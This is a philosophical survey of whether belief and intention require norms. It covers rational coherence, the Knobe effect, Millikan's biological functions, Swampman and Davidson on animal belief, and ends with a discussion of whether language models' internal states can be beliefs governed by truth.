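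In Millar's view, intending something commits people to doing whatever is *in fact* necessary for it. Suppose Ann intends to catch a train that goes from the south station, but believes it goes from the north one. Her intention commits her to going to the south station, while her belief adds a derivative commitment to go to the north station, and she can't meet both. By Bratman's norms, she is coherent if she goes to the north station. Millar agrees that she isn't irrational, because she can't help her ignorance. He treats taking the necessary means as an ideal, and thinks rationality requires us only to strive for it.

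For Millar, a practice is an activity, such as football, that has constitutive rules. The rules may be unwritten. When flatmates discuss who will do what and one says he will buy the food, the others will expect him to do it and blame him if he doesn't and has no excuse. People who take part in a practice are committed to following its rules, but they can discharge this commitment by withdrawing. Millar thinks this explains why a silly rule of etiquette need not give anyone a reason to obey it.

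For Millar, the commitments of belief and intention come from what it is to believe or intend something, whereas a footballer's commitments come from the rules of football and bind only people who play. Ann's commitment to take the necessary means would therefore bind anyone with the same intention, whatever practices they took part in. She can give up that intention, but she can't escape the commitments of intending by leaving a practice, as a footballer can by quitting the game. On this view, people can go wrong in intending as they can in a practice, although intending is not itself a practice.

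Millar's argument that dispositions can't account for this begins with a character trait. A man who knows he is irritable can decide just to watch what his irritability does to him and his friends, perhaps to write a story about it, though this would be unkind. Millar thinks nobody can take the same attitude to their own intentions. Ben can wonder with detached interest whether he will be on the 9:00 tomorrow. Ann can doubt whether she will manage to catch it, and whether she should be going at all, but she can't think "I intend to catch it" and leave open whether this requires anything of her.

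A dispositionalist might add a principle that anyone with the relevant dispositions is committed to taking the means. Millar objects that this principle would itself need explaining, since it is unclear why a mere cluster of dispositions should commit anyone to anything. He compares intending to promising. Being committed to doing something is part of what it is to promise to do it, not a further fact we discover about people who promise. In the same way, he thinks, we already describe Ann as committed when we say that she intends to catch the train.

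Millar describes our relation to our own intentions well, but there may be another explanation for it. Having an intention includes being disposed to treat the matter as settled. Someone who only watched to see what they would do would lack this disposition, and so would lack the intention. That would explain why we can't be mere spectators of our intentions, and the explanation doesn't suppose that intentions bind us. Millar's argument also concerns people who attribute intentions to themselves. Malcolm's dog intends to catch the cat, if it intends anything, but it presumably never thinks about its intention. We can't tell from Ann's attitude to her own intentions whether the dog's intention brings a commitment.

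### Is there a reason to be coherent?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that people have any reason to be coherent as such. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes whether someone has a reason for an attitude from whether it coheres with their other attitudes. Suppose Ann's sister has gone on holiday and Ann has no reason to catch the train. If she decided to leave by 8:30, her attitudes would cohere, but the decision would do her no good. Kolodny can't see why coherence should matter in itself, as friendship and knowledge do.

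Kolodny has to explain why it *seems* that Ann ought to be coherent. According to his "Transparency Account", when we tell people they are being irrational, we point out what they ought to do as they see things. Ann thinks she has good reason to catch the train, so it seems to her that she ought to leave. Whether she really ought to depends on whether her reason is a good one. *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* argues that this account fails and that rationality has a genuine normative role.

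Kolodny can also say that Ann has usually responded wrongly to her reasons. If she has good reason to catch the train, she should intend to leave, and if she doesn't, she shouldn't intend to catch it. *Intentions, Akrasia, and Mere Permissibility* sets out this strategy, which Joseph Raz applied to means and ends and Kolodny extended to other kinds of incoherence. Its defenders have to show that every incoherent combination of attitudes involves a specific mistake of this sort, and that this mistake explains what is wrong with the combination.

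The first task is difficult when two options are equally good. Suppose the 10:00 would suit Ann just as well. Then she may intend to catch the 9:00, and she may also not intend to leave by 8:30, but combining the two still seems wrong. Kolodny could answer that she has a reason not to aim for a train she isn't going to catch, since she will waste her ticket and keep her sister waiting. This answer covers most real cases. If the intention had no bad effects, he would have to say there was nothing wrong with Ann, which isn't obviously false.

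Bratman first defended his norms by arguing that creatures like us, with little time to think, do better if we plan consistently. But this shows only that consistent planning is useful in general, and Ann can still ask why she should be consistent *this morning*. In later work, Bratman answers that coherence is part of governing one's own life. People govern themselves only if it is clear where they stand, and Ann has no clear position on catching the 9:00 while she intends to catch it but doesn't intend to do what she thinks it takes. So if she can govern her life and has a reason to do so, she has a reason to avoid this incoherence, even when it does her no harm.

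The reply is plausible for someone whose plans are in chaos, though it may exaggerate the importance of one train. It also gives the norm a narrower basis than Millar does. Ann's reason to be coherent comes from the value of governing her own life, and a creature that couldn't govern its own life might still have intentions. So Bratman could be right about Ann even if no norm binds everything that has intentions. The argument that merely regular systems have no intentions needs that more general norm.

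### The chairman and the environment

Norms of a different kind affect what people say about each other's actions. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, with the predicted results.

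Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the others said he helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar difference with 42 people who read about a lieutenant sending soldiers to the top of a hill. When the move put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he had done this intentionally, compared with 30% when it took them out of the line of fire. Across both experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame but only 1.4 for praise.

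Larger studies have confirmed the result. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, asked 7,982 people to rate how intentional the side effect was on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.34 for harm and 2.17 for help. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, asked a random sample of 2,295 people living in private households in Germany to answer yes or no, as in the original study. They found an even larger difference, with 90.5% saying that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment and 7.5% that he intentionally helped it. After allowing for other characteristics, the difference was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among natives, and about 11 points larger among managers.

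It is less clear why people answer this way. *The Knobe Effect* divides the explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that don't. Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman, for example, suggested that people say "intentionally" to convey blame, because "he didn't do it intentionally" sounds like an excuse. But the participants in Germany rated how much blame the chairman deserved before they answered the question about intention, so they had less need to convey blame through that answer. Knobe and Dean Pettit later proposed that we judge whether an action is intentional by comparing the person's attitude with the one we expect of them. We expect people to be somewhat reluctant to harm the environment and to have some wish to help it, so the same indifference seems too favourable towards harm and not favourable enough towards help.

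Whichever explanation is right, the experiments concern the word "intentionally", and what the chairman *intended* is a separate question. He had no plan to harm the environment, and if the programme had turned out harmless, he would not have looked for another way to do damage. Bratman thinks people can bring about a side effect intentionally without intending it. So even if moral norms are part of what "intentionally" means, they need not be part of what an intention is.

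Norms can also influence a judgement without being part of what it is about. Referees may give more fouls against the visiting team when the home crowd is shouting, but the shouting isn't part of what makes a tackle a foul. Moral disapproval might similarly distort people's judgements about the chairman. Knobe himself warned that ordinary language is not decisive, since people may call side effects intentional when they aren't.

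Suppose, though, that people are not mistaken, and an effect does count as intentional partly because it is bad. The concept would then contain a norm, but that norm would not govern the chairman's intentions. Similarly, a dandelion in the lawn is a weed partly because gardeners don't want it there, but it hasn't failed to do anything it ought to have done. Unlike the dandelion, the chairman is morally answerable for the damage, but he violates none of Bratman's norms in either story, because he intends to make money, believes that the programme will make it and starts the programme.

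## Error in animals: biological function and the idea of being mistaken

Male hoverflies hover in one place for much of the day, waiting for females to fly past. They chase almost anything that looks the right size, including pebbles and distant birds. Nobody taught them to do this, and no other hoverfly corrects one that chases a pebble. If chasing a pebble is still a mistake, then mistakes need neither a community nor a stated rule. Ruth Millikan thinks it is a mistake, and she explains why in terms of biological function, the notion biologists use when they say what hearts and glands are for.

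### What hearts are for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping, which is why hearts exist today, while the noise made no difference. Philosophers call this account of function *etiological* because it appeals to causal history. It implies that a heart is still a heart even if it can't pump, since it comes from a line of organs that natural selection preserved for pumping. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that a man's pineal gland can have the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any. So a thing can have a function without being disposed to perform it.

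It is hard to say which histories give a thing a function. In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why it is there. But suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current through, and the current keeps him gripping, so on Wright's definition the function of his grip is to let the current through. Wright later added that the effect must be beneficial, while most other philosophers require a process of selection. A thing can also lose its function. Emus have wings because their ancestors flew, but selection no longer preserves those wings for flight, and an emu that can't fly has nothing wrong with it.

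### The hoverfly's two rules

In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Millikan (1990) uses findings by the biologists Collett and Land. A male hoverfly doesn't fly straight at a female, because by the time he got there she would have gone. He turns away from her and accelerates along a line that will cross her path. Females are all about the same size, so he first sees them at about the same distance, 0.7 metres. They cruise at about 8 metres per second, and he accelerates at about 30 to 35 metres per second squared. Since these figures hardly vary, the right turn depends only on how far her image is from the centre of his retina and how fast it is moving:

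turn = angle of the image − (angular velocity of the image ÷ 10) ± 180°

If the image is at 60° and moving at 100° per second, this gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130° in the other direction. Perhaps no hoverfly has ever been in exactly this position, but the rule still applies.

Millikan calls this the *proximal* rule because it concerns what happens at the fly's eye. The *distal* rule, "If you see a female, catch it," concerns the world further away. The hoverfly follows the distal rule by following the proximal one. When he chases a bird, he follows the proximal rule but fails to follow the distal one. If a gust of wind turns him the right way, his movement fits the proximal rule by accident, and Millikan doesn't count this as following it. A blind male can't follow either rule, but both still apply to him.

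The male hoverfly's behaviour also fits what Millikan calls the "overkill rule", the rule of chasing anything that takes up about half a degree of his field of view, and fits it much better than the distal rule. If his dispositions determined which rule he was following, it would be the overkill rule, and chasing a pebble would be correct. Millikan replies that chasing pebbles never helped any hoverfly reproduce. The mechanism in his brain exists because it sometimes led earlier males to females, so its function is to catch females. It has this function even though he usually fails, just as sperm have tails because some of them reached an egg, though very few ever do.

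Millikan also appeals to selection to rule out odd rules like Kripke's quus. Suppose no female's image has ever crossed a male's retina at between 500° and 510° per second in one particular direction. Then every successful chase in history also fits the "quoverfly rule", which is the proximal rule with an exception that he does nothing in that case. Millikan replies that the exception played no part in any male's success, so the explanation of that success doesn't need it. Similarly, her coat keeps her warm because it has a fur lining, and the explanation doesn't need to add that the coat is red.

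She then supposes that all normal hoverflies have a blind spot for those speeds and do nothing when an image crosses at them. The quoverfly rule would then fit everything they are disposed to do. But doing nothing at those speeds never helped a hoverfly to reproduce, so it is still not what the mechanism is for. This account clearly improves on the simple dispositional theories, because it allows the standard to differ from what every normal member of the species would do.

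Millikan admits that the argument assumes the exception really is an added complication and doesn't just look like one because of our language. Like Lewis, she relies on a difference between natural and artificial properties. She says she aims to solve Kripke's problem, not to defend common-sense views about what the world contains.

### Rats, poodles and "plus"

Nobody inherits a rule for the word "plus", so Millikan also needs functions that an individual can acquire. Rats inherit a rule to avoid anything that tastes like what they ate in the few hours before falling ill. A rat that falls ill after eating soap therefore acquires the purpose of avoiding anything that tastes like soap, even if no rat has had that purpose before. This purpose follows from the inherited rule and what happened to the rat, just as the turn of 130° follows from the formula and a particular image.

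The rat can also learn the wrong lesson. Suppose the soap was harmless and an infection made the rat ill. The rat has followed its proximal rule, but avoiding soap doesn't keep it away from poison. This is much closer to a mistaken belief than a damaged heart is, because the rat's organs are all working properly and the problem lies in its surroundings. The mistake also doesn't depend on another rat noticing it.

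Millikan applies the same idea to a circus poodle on a bicycle. Dogs did not evolve to cycle, but the poodle learned to do it using mechanisms that helped earlier dogs get food. She thinks human intentions are also biological purposes of this kind. Otherwise, she argues, human belief and desire would be an accidental by-product of systems that exist for something else. On her account, we mean plus by "plus" because inherited mechanisms for forming concepts have operated on our lessons in arithmetic.

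This also answers Wittgenstein's worry that each rule needs another rule to interpret it. According to Millikan, the regress ends with a purpose that nobody has to express, like the hoverfly's.

Millikan's theory deals better with Smith, who never carries, than the theories of Warren, Pettit and Ginsborg do. If Smith has an ordinary human brain and had ordinary lessons, she means what her classmates mean, and 115 is a mistake even if she never finds out. But Millikan leaves it to psychologists to say which inherited rules lead from a few worked examples to addition. For the hoverfly, we know the mechanism and can see which effects explain its survival, but we know neither in any detail for "plus". The hoverfly case therefore shows what a solution would look like, but we do not yet have one for "plus".

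### What the frog is snapping at

A frog will flick out its tongue at a passing fly, and also at a small pellet that somebody throws past it. Cells in its eye respond to small, dark, moving things, and in the ponds where frogs evolved these were mostly flies. Philosophers have argued for decades about what the frog's visual state represents. The answer affects which snaps are mistakes:

| If the state means | Snapping at a pellet is | Snapping at an edible beetle is |
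|---|---|---|
| "fly" | a mistake | a mistake |
| "food" | a mistake | correct |
| "small, dark, moving thing" | correct | correct, if the beetle is small and dark |

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog is after flies, food or small dark things. A frog that caught flies also caught food and small dark things, and would have left just as many descendants whichever of these we say it was after. PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* describes this kind of indeterminacy as the main objection to explaining content by function.

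Millikan can apply the test she used for the coat. Flies kept frogs alive because they were nourishing, not because they were small and dark, which favours "food". Karen Neander, another defender of biological functions, prefers something like "small, dark, moving thing", because the job of the frog's visual system is to detect such things. A physiologist would not say that the frog's eye had malfunctioned when it responded to a passing pellet.

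Both answers are reasonable, since they concern different parts of the frog. The eye has performed its function, but the snap has not produced a meal, as when the hoverfly follows his proximal rule and ends up behind a bird. So it may be unsettled whether the frog *misrepresents* the pellet. But if a nerve misfires and the frog snaps at empty air, its state is wrong on all three readings. Fodor's objection makes it uncertain what the frog is wrong about, and sometimes whether it is wrong, but doesn't show that it is never wrong.

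Even so, few people would say that the frog *believes* there is a fly in front of it. It makes much the same movement whenever it gets the same sort of stimulus. Malcolm's dog can bark at the oak, run round it, sniff the trunk or go and look elsewhere, and one state about the cat's whereabouts helps explain all of these. A heart can also fail to perform its function, yet it has no beliefs. Biological function can therefore explain how something can be in error, but it is not enough for belief.

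### A duplicate with no history

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson thought the copy would mean nothing by its words and have no thoughts, because it had never learned words by encountering the things they refer to.

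Defenders of etiological functions usually have to agree, though for a different reason. Natural selection never preserved any of Swampman's parts, so his heart isn't for pumping and his brain isn't for keeping track of cats. If he saw the cat run towards the oak and went to look for it there, he would not be wrong about where it was. Most people find this very hard to accept, since he would do and say exactly what Davidson would have.

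One reply is that the theory explains what beliefs really are, as chemistry explains what water is. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but was not H₂O would not be water, even if we were inclined to call it water. Fred Dretske adds the example of a whirlwind that assembles an exact copy of his Toyota. The needle on its fuel gauge moves, but nobody made it to indicate petrol, so according to Dretske it doesn't represent how much there is. The example is less convincing if the needle happens to follow the level of petrol, because a driver who found the car could start relying on the gauge within a day.

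Lalor's *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (1998) offers a similar compromise. Swampman's states could acquire content once the structures behind them continued to exist for a causal reason of the sort that gives things functions. If so, Swampman has to wait a little before he can be wrong about the cat, which is still odd. The problem also arises in real animals, because when a mutation gives one animal a new mechanism, that mechanism has no history of selection, however well it works.

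These cases count against the claim that a history of selection is *necessary* for belief. To reject premise (3), that regularities alone never amount to a norm, Millikan needs only the claim that such a history is enough for error. The cases don't affect that claim, and the hoverfly, unlike Swampman, has such a history.

### Is a function a norm?

In *Norms, History and the Constitution of the Mental*, Dretske considers an argument that connects Swampman with normativism: thinking requires a difference between how things are and how they are supposed to be, only a process like natural selection or learning can produce this difference, and so something that came into existence by accident can't think. On this view minds need a history, as fossils do. A stone that happened to be shaped exactly like an ammonite would not be a fossil. Dretske did not find the arguments for the view entirely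 convincing. His Toyota example shows that he took history seriously, but he also denied that beliefs are normative by nature.

Papineau can consistently explain content by function and reject a special norm for belief, because "supposed to" may mean very little here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of these theories generally take the "norms" of function to be descriptive. When they say that a heart is supposed to pump, they mean that hearts were preserved because they pumped and that a particular heart can malfunction, and no "ought" follows from this without a further premise.

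Millikan herself goes further, claiming that "true" is a normative word and that biological purposes supply a standard, which mere dispositions never do. But her own examples suggest that this standard has little authority. Suppose a rat falls ill after eating corn, and corn is now the only food it can get. On her account, the rat has acquired the purpose of not eating corn, and it will starve if it achieves that purpose. We would hardly say that it ought to leave the corn alone. *Teleological Functionalism* similarly objects that knowing what served our ancestors doesn't tell us what we should do now.

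Paul Sheldon Davies goes further and denies that selection produces standards of any kind. Brandon, in a review also titled *Norms of Nature*, describes Davies's book *Norms of Nature* (2001) as a sustained attack on what Davies sees as a rearguard defence of outdated ways of thinking about nature. Davies argues that selected functions don't even allow for malfunction. If hearts form a kind because they have the feature that selection favoured, then an organ that can't pump lacks that feature, so it doesn't belong to the kind and can't be a defective member of it.

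The obvious reply is that an organ is a heart because of its descent, whether or not it works. Neander and Alex Rosenberg suggest tracing an organ's line of inheritance, then asking what selection was preserving in the relevant part of that line. A heart that can't pump still belongs to the line. This seems to allow for malfunction, though it doesn't make malfunction a violation of an "ought".

Davies prefers the other main theory of function, which a review of *Norms of Nature* calls the systemic capacity theory. On this theory, a part's function is what it contributes to something the larger system can do, so the heart's function is to help circulate the blood. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Functions*, Davies still defends a version of this as the one true theory. Swampman's heart has a function on this theory because it circulates his blood as well as anybody's. But a heart that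 can't pump contributes nothing, so it is hard to see what standard the theory could say it fails to meet, other than our expectations.

Suppose Millikan is right, and Davies wrong, that selection makes some states correct and others incorrect. Defenders of the argument about mere regularity then have a problem whichever way they use the word "norm". If biological function counts as a norm, regularities and their history can amount to a norm, and premise (3) is false. If it doesn't count because no "ought" follows from it, states can be correct or incorrect without a norm, and premise (2) is false. To avoid both conclusions, defenders have to show that functions don't make states correct or incorrect in the sense that matters for belief.

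### Must a believer know it could be wrong?

Davidson offered a reason for thinking that animals don't have beliefs. In *Rational Animals*, he asks what would make any creature rational, without deciding whether dolphins or primates are. He answers that a creature is rational if it has beliefs and other attitudes with content. He had argued in *Thought and Talk* (1975) that a creature can't have beliefs unless it understands that a belief may be false. If so, being in error, as the hoverfly is, isn't enough for having beliefs. The hoverfly would also need some idea of what an error is.

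Murphy, in *Donald Davidson*, illustrates this with the hammer orchid, whose lip resembles a female wasp. Male wasps try to mate with it and spread the orchid's pollen. Whether a wasp has made a mistake seems to depend on whether it was trying to mate or to have offspring, but the wasp makes no such distinction. A man who embraced a plant shaped like a woman might believe it was a woman, or might know it was a plant and not care. Murphy thinks that only the man can have a mistaken belief. Millikan could answer that the wasp's behaviour has both a proximal and a distal purpose, whether or not the wasp can tell them apart. That would account for an error, but Davidson asked whether the error belongs to a belief.

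Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, sets out Davidson's argument as two premises. Anything with beliefs has the concept of belief, and anything with that concept has a language. Malcolm's dog has no language, so by this argument it has no beliefs about the cat.

Davidson supports the first step by appealing to surprise. In an example that Notes from the Wired retells, a man believes he has a coin in his pocket, feels for it and is surprised to find nothing. If he had had no belief about his pocket, finding nothing would not have surprised him. Davidson thinks that to be surprised, the man has to notice the contrast between what he believed and what he has found, so he needs a belief about his earlier belief.

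It is doubtful that even the man's surprise requires the thought that his earlier belief was false. He believed there was a coin and now believes there isn't, and that change alone might startle him. He may well have the thought too, because he is an adult who can talk about beliefs. Even if surprise did require it, Davidson would still have to show that a creature can't have beliefs unless it can be surprised in this way.

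Davidson's second step relies on what he calls triangulation. Murphy explains it with two monkeys that scream and climb a tree when they see a lion. One evening, in poor light, one of them responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey sees both the lion and the wrong response, so it has an example of a mistake. A monkey on its own might also take a lion for a gazelle and suffer for it, but according to Davidson it could never get the idea that it had been mistaken.

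But these monkeys scream and climb rather than talk. Roskies objects that nothing in triangulation requires the interaction to involve language. She adds that a creature can't use a companion to discover that there is a world outside its own mind unless it already takes the companion to be part of that world.

### Infants, chimpanzees and the concept of belief

Experiments bear on Davidson's argument in different ways depending on what "the concept of belief" means. Roskies distinguishes three versions of it.

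Psychologists test the most demanding version of the concept of belief with stories about false belief. In one story, a boy puts some chocolate in a cupboard, and somebody moves it while he is out. When asked where he will look for it, most children under about four point to where the chocolate really is. Yet children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be absurd to deny that they have beliefs. So if this test measures the concept of belief, children can have beliefs without having that concept, and Davidson's first step fails.

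Some psychologists think the test is too hard because it relies on language. In a study by Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), fifteen-month-olds saw a toy change hiding places when a woman did not. They looked longer when she then reached for the new place, as if they had expected her to look in the old one. If these infants understand false belief, they do so with hardly any language, and the second step of Davidson's argument fails instead. Roskies allows that the result may have other interpretations, and some later attempts to replicate findings of this kind have failed. But Davidson gains little if the infants lack the concept, because the three-year-olds who can talk but fail the test are still a problem for his argument.

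The least demanding version requires only a grasp that things may not be as one takes them to be, and it fits Davidson's remarks about surprise. Karen Wynn (1992) showed five-month-old infants a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then added a second toy behind the screen. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Other researchers have found similar reactions in monkeys. Roskies concludes that surprise doesn't depend on language.

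Davidson could reply that looking longer is not surprise in his sense, since an infant might compare a mental image of two toys with the sight of one and stare because they differ. Roskies describes this process and says that if the infant trusts its eyes over its image, we might credit it with a notion of reality. That is generous, since a burglar alarm also compares what it detects with a stored pattern. But the reply does not help Davidson much. Even if Wynn's infants only detect a mismatch, they still seem to have *expected* two toys, and he has given no independent reason for refusing to call that expectation a belief.

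Roskies's third version lies between these and requires a creature to attribute mental states to others. Hare and colleagues (2000) tested pairs of chimpanzees competing for food and found that low-ranking animals went for food that a dominant rival could not see. Perhaps they understood what the rival saw, or perhaps they had only learned that food behind a barrier is safe to take. Even if they understood what the rival saw, they need not have thought of it as having *beliefs*. Roskies finds the evidence weakest for this version, but she finds no argument in Davidson for why a believer should have to attribute beliefs to anyone else.

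She thinks the argument seems convincing because readers slide from one version to another. Every believer plausibly has some minimal grasp of how things can turn out otherwise, and a full theory of other people's beliefs plausibly requires language, but no single version of the argument makes both steps true. Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) finds Davidson's defence of both steps too compressed to be convincing. In *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000), Glock rejects the claim that belief requires the concept of belief, though he thinks animals without language can have only simple thoughts.

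Another difficulty is that a creature must be able to have beliefs before it can believe that one of them was false. Davidson would say that the two abilities develop together, once creatures begin to talk to each other. But when Malcolm's dog finally hears the cat in the maple and runs over to it, the dog seems to correct its belief about where the cat is without having any beliefs about its own beliefs.

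## Whether language models can have beliefs if belief requires norms

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that might come next in a text. Developers first train it on a very large amount of existing text, adjusting its internal settings, called weights, until it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. For example, after "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", from the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the model should give a high probability to "way" (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*). In a second stage, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights again to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Chatbots such as ChatGPT have gone through both stages.

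A language model learns patterns in text and then patterns in what raters prefer. Developers train it for a purpose, and a system's history matters too, so a norm might apply to the model even though it looks like a clear case of a system with only regularities. Its internal states might have truth as their standard, as beliefs do, or it might be answerable for what it says, as people are.

### Correct without being true

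Hofweber and colleagues assume that some of a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of these are beliefs. Unlike an imagining, a belief is defective if it is false. They argue that a model that has only learned to predict text has no beliefs, because its representations are there to help it predict what comes next. These representations are defective if they lead to bad predictions, but not simply because they are false.

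Suppose many texts repeat the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains. A model that represented the myth as true might predict these texts very well, and so do what it was supposed to do. Hofweber and colleagues say the same about a model's whole picture of the world. If a simple but inaccurate picture were the most efficient way to learn the text, its inaccuracy would not be a flaw.

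Hofweber and colleagues allow that the model's states can be better or worse at what they are for, and deny only that truth is the standard for judging them. Their argument therefore differs from the argument that regularities never amount to a norm.

They also think that further training can change the standard. If raters reward truthful answers, this training selects internal states partly for contributing to truthfulness, and truth becomes part of what those states are for. Connecting the model to a camera might have the same effect, because its states would then respond to what is in front of it. Training it on text that developers chose for being true might also have this effect. Text that merely happens to be true isn't enough, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do.

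Suppose two companies train identical models on the same encyclopedia, which one company chose because it is accurate and the other because it is free. Oddly, this last condition implies that only the first company's model would have beliefs, even if both models ended up with exactly the same weights. Anyone who explains belief by history has to accept that duplicates can differ in whether they have beliefs, as the case of Swampman showed, but here the histories differ only in the companies' reasons for choosing the encyclopedia.

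### Truth as a means to prediction

The argument about prediction may also prove too much. Natural selection favours animals that survive and reproduce, whether or not their beliefs are true. If truth can't be the standard for a state that represents the world only as a means to something else, then it isn't the standard for the beliefs of dogs or people either. But something can have a standard of its own even when it serves a further purpose. For example, a heart is defective if it doesn't pump blood, even though pumping blood is only a means to survival.

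Goldstein and Levinstein use this idea to argue against Emily Bender and colleagues, who in 2021 called language models "stochastic parrots" that reproduce patterns in text without understanding it. Representing some physics helps a model predict the next word of a physics textbook, so training a model to predict words may select internal states because they keep track of the world. Goldstein and Levinstein compare this with biological function, and think it doesn't matter that mutations are random while training adjusts the weights to reduce errors.

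Their main example is a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in Othello, a game played with black and white discs on a board of sixty-four squares. The lists contained neither the rules nor any description of the board, but the model learned to continue them with legal moves. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or no disc. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

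That alone doesn't show that the model used this information, because a powerful probe could compute the position from traces of the earlier moves. So Li and colleagues changed the internal activity to match a different position, and the model's predictions changed accordingly. They had also picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The model did equally well in those games.

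Suppose the state for one square indicates "black" when the disc there is white, and the model therefore predicts an illegal move. This state seems to have failed because it is false. Training preserved such states because they usually matched the board, just as natural selection preserved the hoverfly's mechanism because it sometimes led to females. By contrast, a state that represented the myth about the brain would have helped with prediction *by* being false. So Hofweber and colleagues are right about some of the states of a model that only predicts text, but probably not about all of them.

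We need not conclude that the Othello model believes anything. Its states only help it continue lists of moves, which makes it more like the frog than like Malcolm's dog. Larger models are better candidates. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produces its answers. When it wrote poetry, it picked out possible rhyming words before writing the line that led up to them. It also combined separately stored facts to answer a question, and used many of the same internal features in English, French and Chinese. A state that contributes to so many different answers has more of the flexibility we expect of a belief. A normativist will also want to know what the state *ought* to do, which these experiments don't show. For that we have to look at why training preserved it.

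### What raters reward

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal faces a difficulty because raters can only reward what they *believe* to be true. If a rater thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, they will rate "Sydney" above "Canberra", and the developers will adjust the model to make such answers more likely.

Chasing pebbles never helped a hoverfly to reproduce, but a model gets the same reward for a falsehood that raters accept as for a truth. The raters' approval explains the reward in every case, so we could equally say that the model's states are for producing answers that raters will approve of. "Sydney" was correct on that description. Raters also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant, and a state may have survived training because it made an answer pleasant to read.

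One reply is that children are in the same position. When parents teach a child the word "red", they praise her for calling things red that they themselves think are red, so under a red lamp they will praise her for calling a white swatch red. Nobody concludes that she is learning to say what her parents think. This reply has some force, but the child can also look at the swatch again in daylight. A chatbot can do something similar only if it has a camera or can look things up.

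Appealing instead to what the raters are trying to do gives us a norm that applies to the raters. If the company has told them to reward true answers, the rater who rewards "Sydney" has made a mistake. The model has a standard only in the way a clock has one because its owner wants it to keep time, and a clock that runs slow hasn't violated an obligation.

The difficulty largely disappears where the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Developers also train models on sums and programming problems that another program checks, and there "115" gets no reward for 68 plus 57, however many people would have accepted it. For most other questions, models are rewarded for answers that raters find true, and this rewards truth only as far as the raters know the subject. If all the raters share a mistake, the model isn't penalized for making it too. Natural selection differs in this respect, because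 a tribe that took a poisonous berry for food would suffer for it even if everyone agreed.

### Consistency and degrees of belief

Hofweber and colleagues argue that if truth is the standard for a model's beliefs, the beliefs should also be consistent, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. They don't think this applies to a model that only predicts text. Human beings learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, but such a model learns from what people write, and people contradict one another. A model that learned to be consistent would therefore have learned the text badly.

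They extend the point to *credences*, or degrees of belief. A model gives probabilities to words, not to claims, so they propose a way to get from one to the other. We ask the model whether a claim is true and compare the probability of answers that agree with the probability of answers that disagree:

credence = probability of agreeing ÷ (probability of agreeing + probability of disagreeing)

Suppose we ask a model whether it is raining in Paris. The model gives a probability of 60% to "yes" or an equivalent such as "yeah", 20% to "no" or an equivalent, and 20% to evasions such as "I can't check the weather". We exclude the evasions, so the model's credence that it is raining is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75.

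If we also ask whether it is *not* raining, the model may have a credence of 0.4 in that. The two credences then add up to 1.15, although the probabilities of rain and no rain have to add up to 1. The definition allows this. Hofweber and colleagues think such a mismatch would count against the model's rationality, not against the definition.

To explain why the model ought to do better, they use a result that James Joyce, a philosopher of probability, proved in 1998. We can measure the inaccuracy of credences by taking the difference between each credence and the truth, counted as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and then adding the squares of the differences. For any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and are less inaccurate *whatever* the facts are. In our example:

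| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Inaccuracy if it is raining | Inaccuracy if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.2225 | 0.9225 |
| 0.675 | 0.325 | 0.2113 | 0.9113 |

The second row is better in both kinds of weather. But the proof shows what a model ought to do only if the model is already subject to a norm of truth that requires it to be accurate. Hofweber and colleagues accept this when they exempt models that only predict text.

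It is hard to test whether models respond to a norm of consistency. When a chatbot contradicts itself, it may be violating the norm, or it may be accurately reproducing inconsistencies in the text it learned from. To separate these possibilities, Peter Hase, Hofweber and others trained a model from scratch in 2024 on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. The model's internal probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in the text. Hofweber and colleagues regard this result as largely favourable to the idea that rational norms are effective in models, but a system that only predicted text would produce it too. It would be more interesting if a model trained on inconsistent text, then rewarded for true answers on some topics, became more consistent on *other* topics. Even then, a dispositionalist could accept that the model had a general disposition to be consistent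 without adding that it ought to be consistent.

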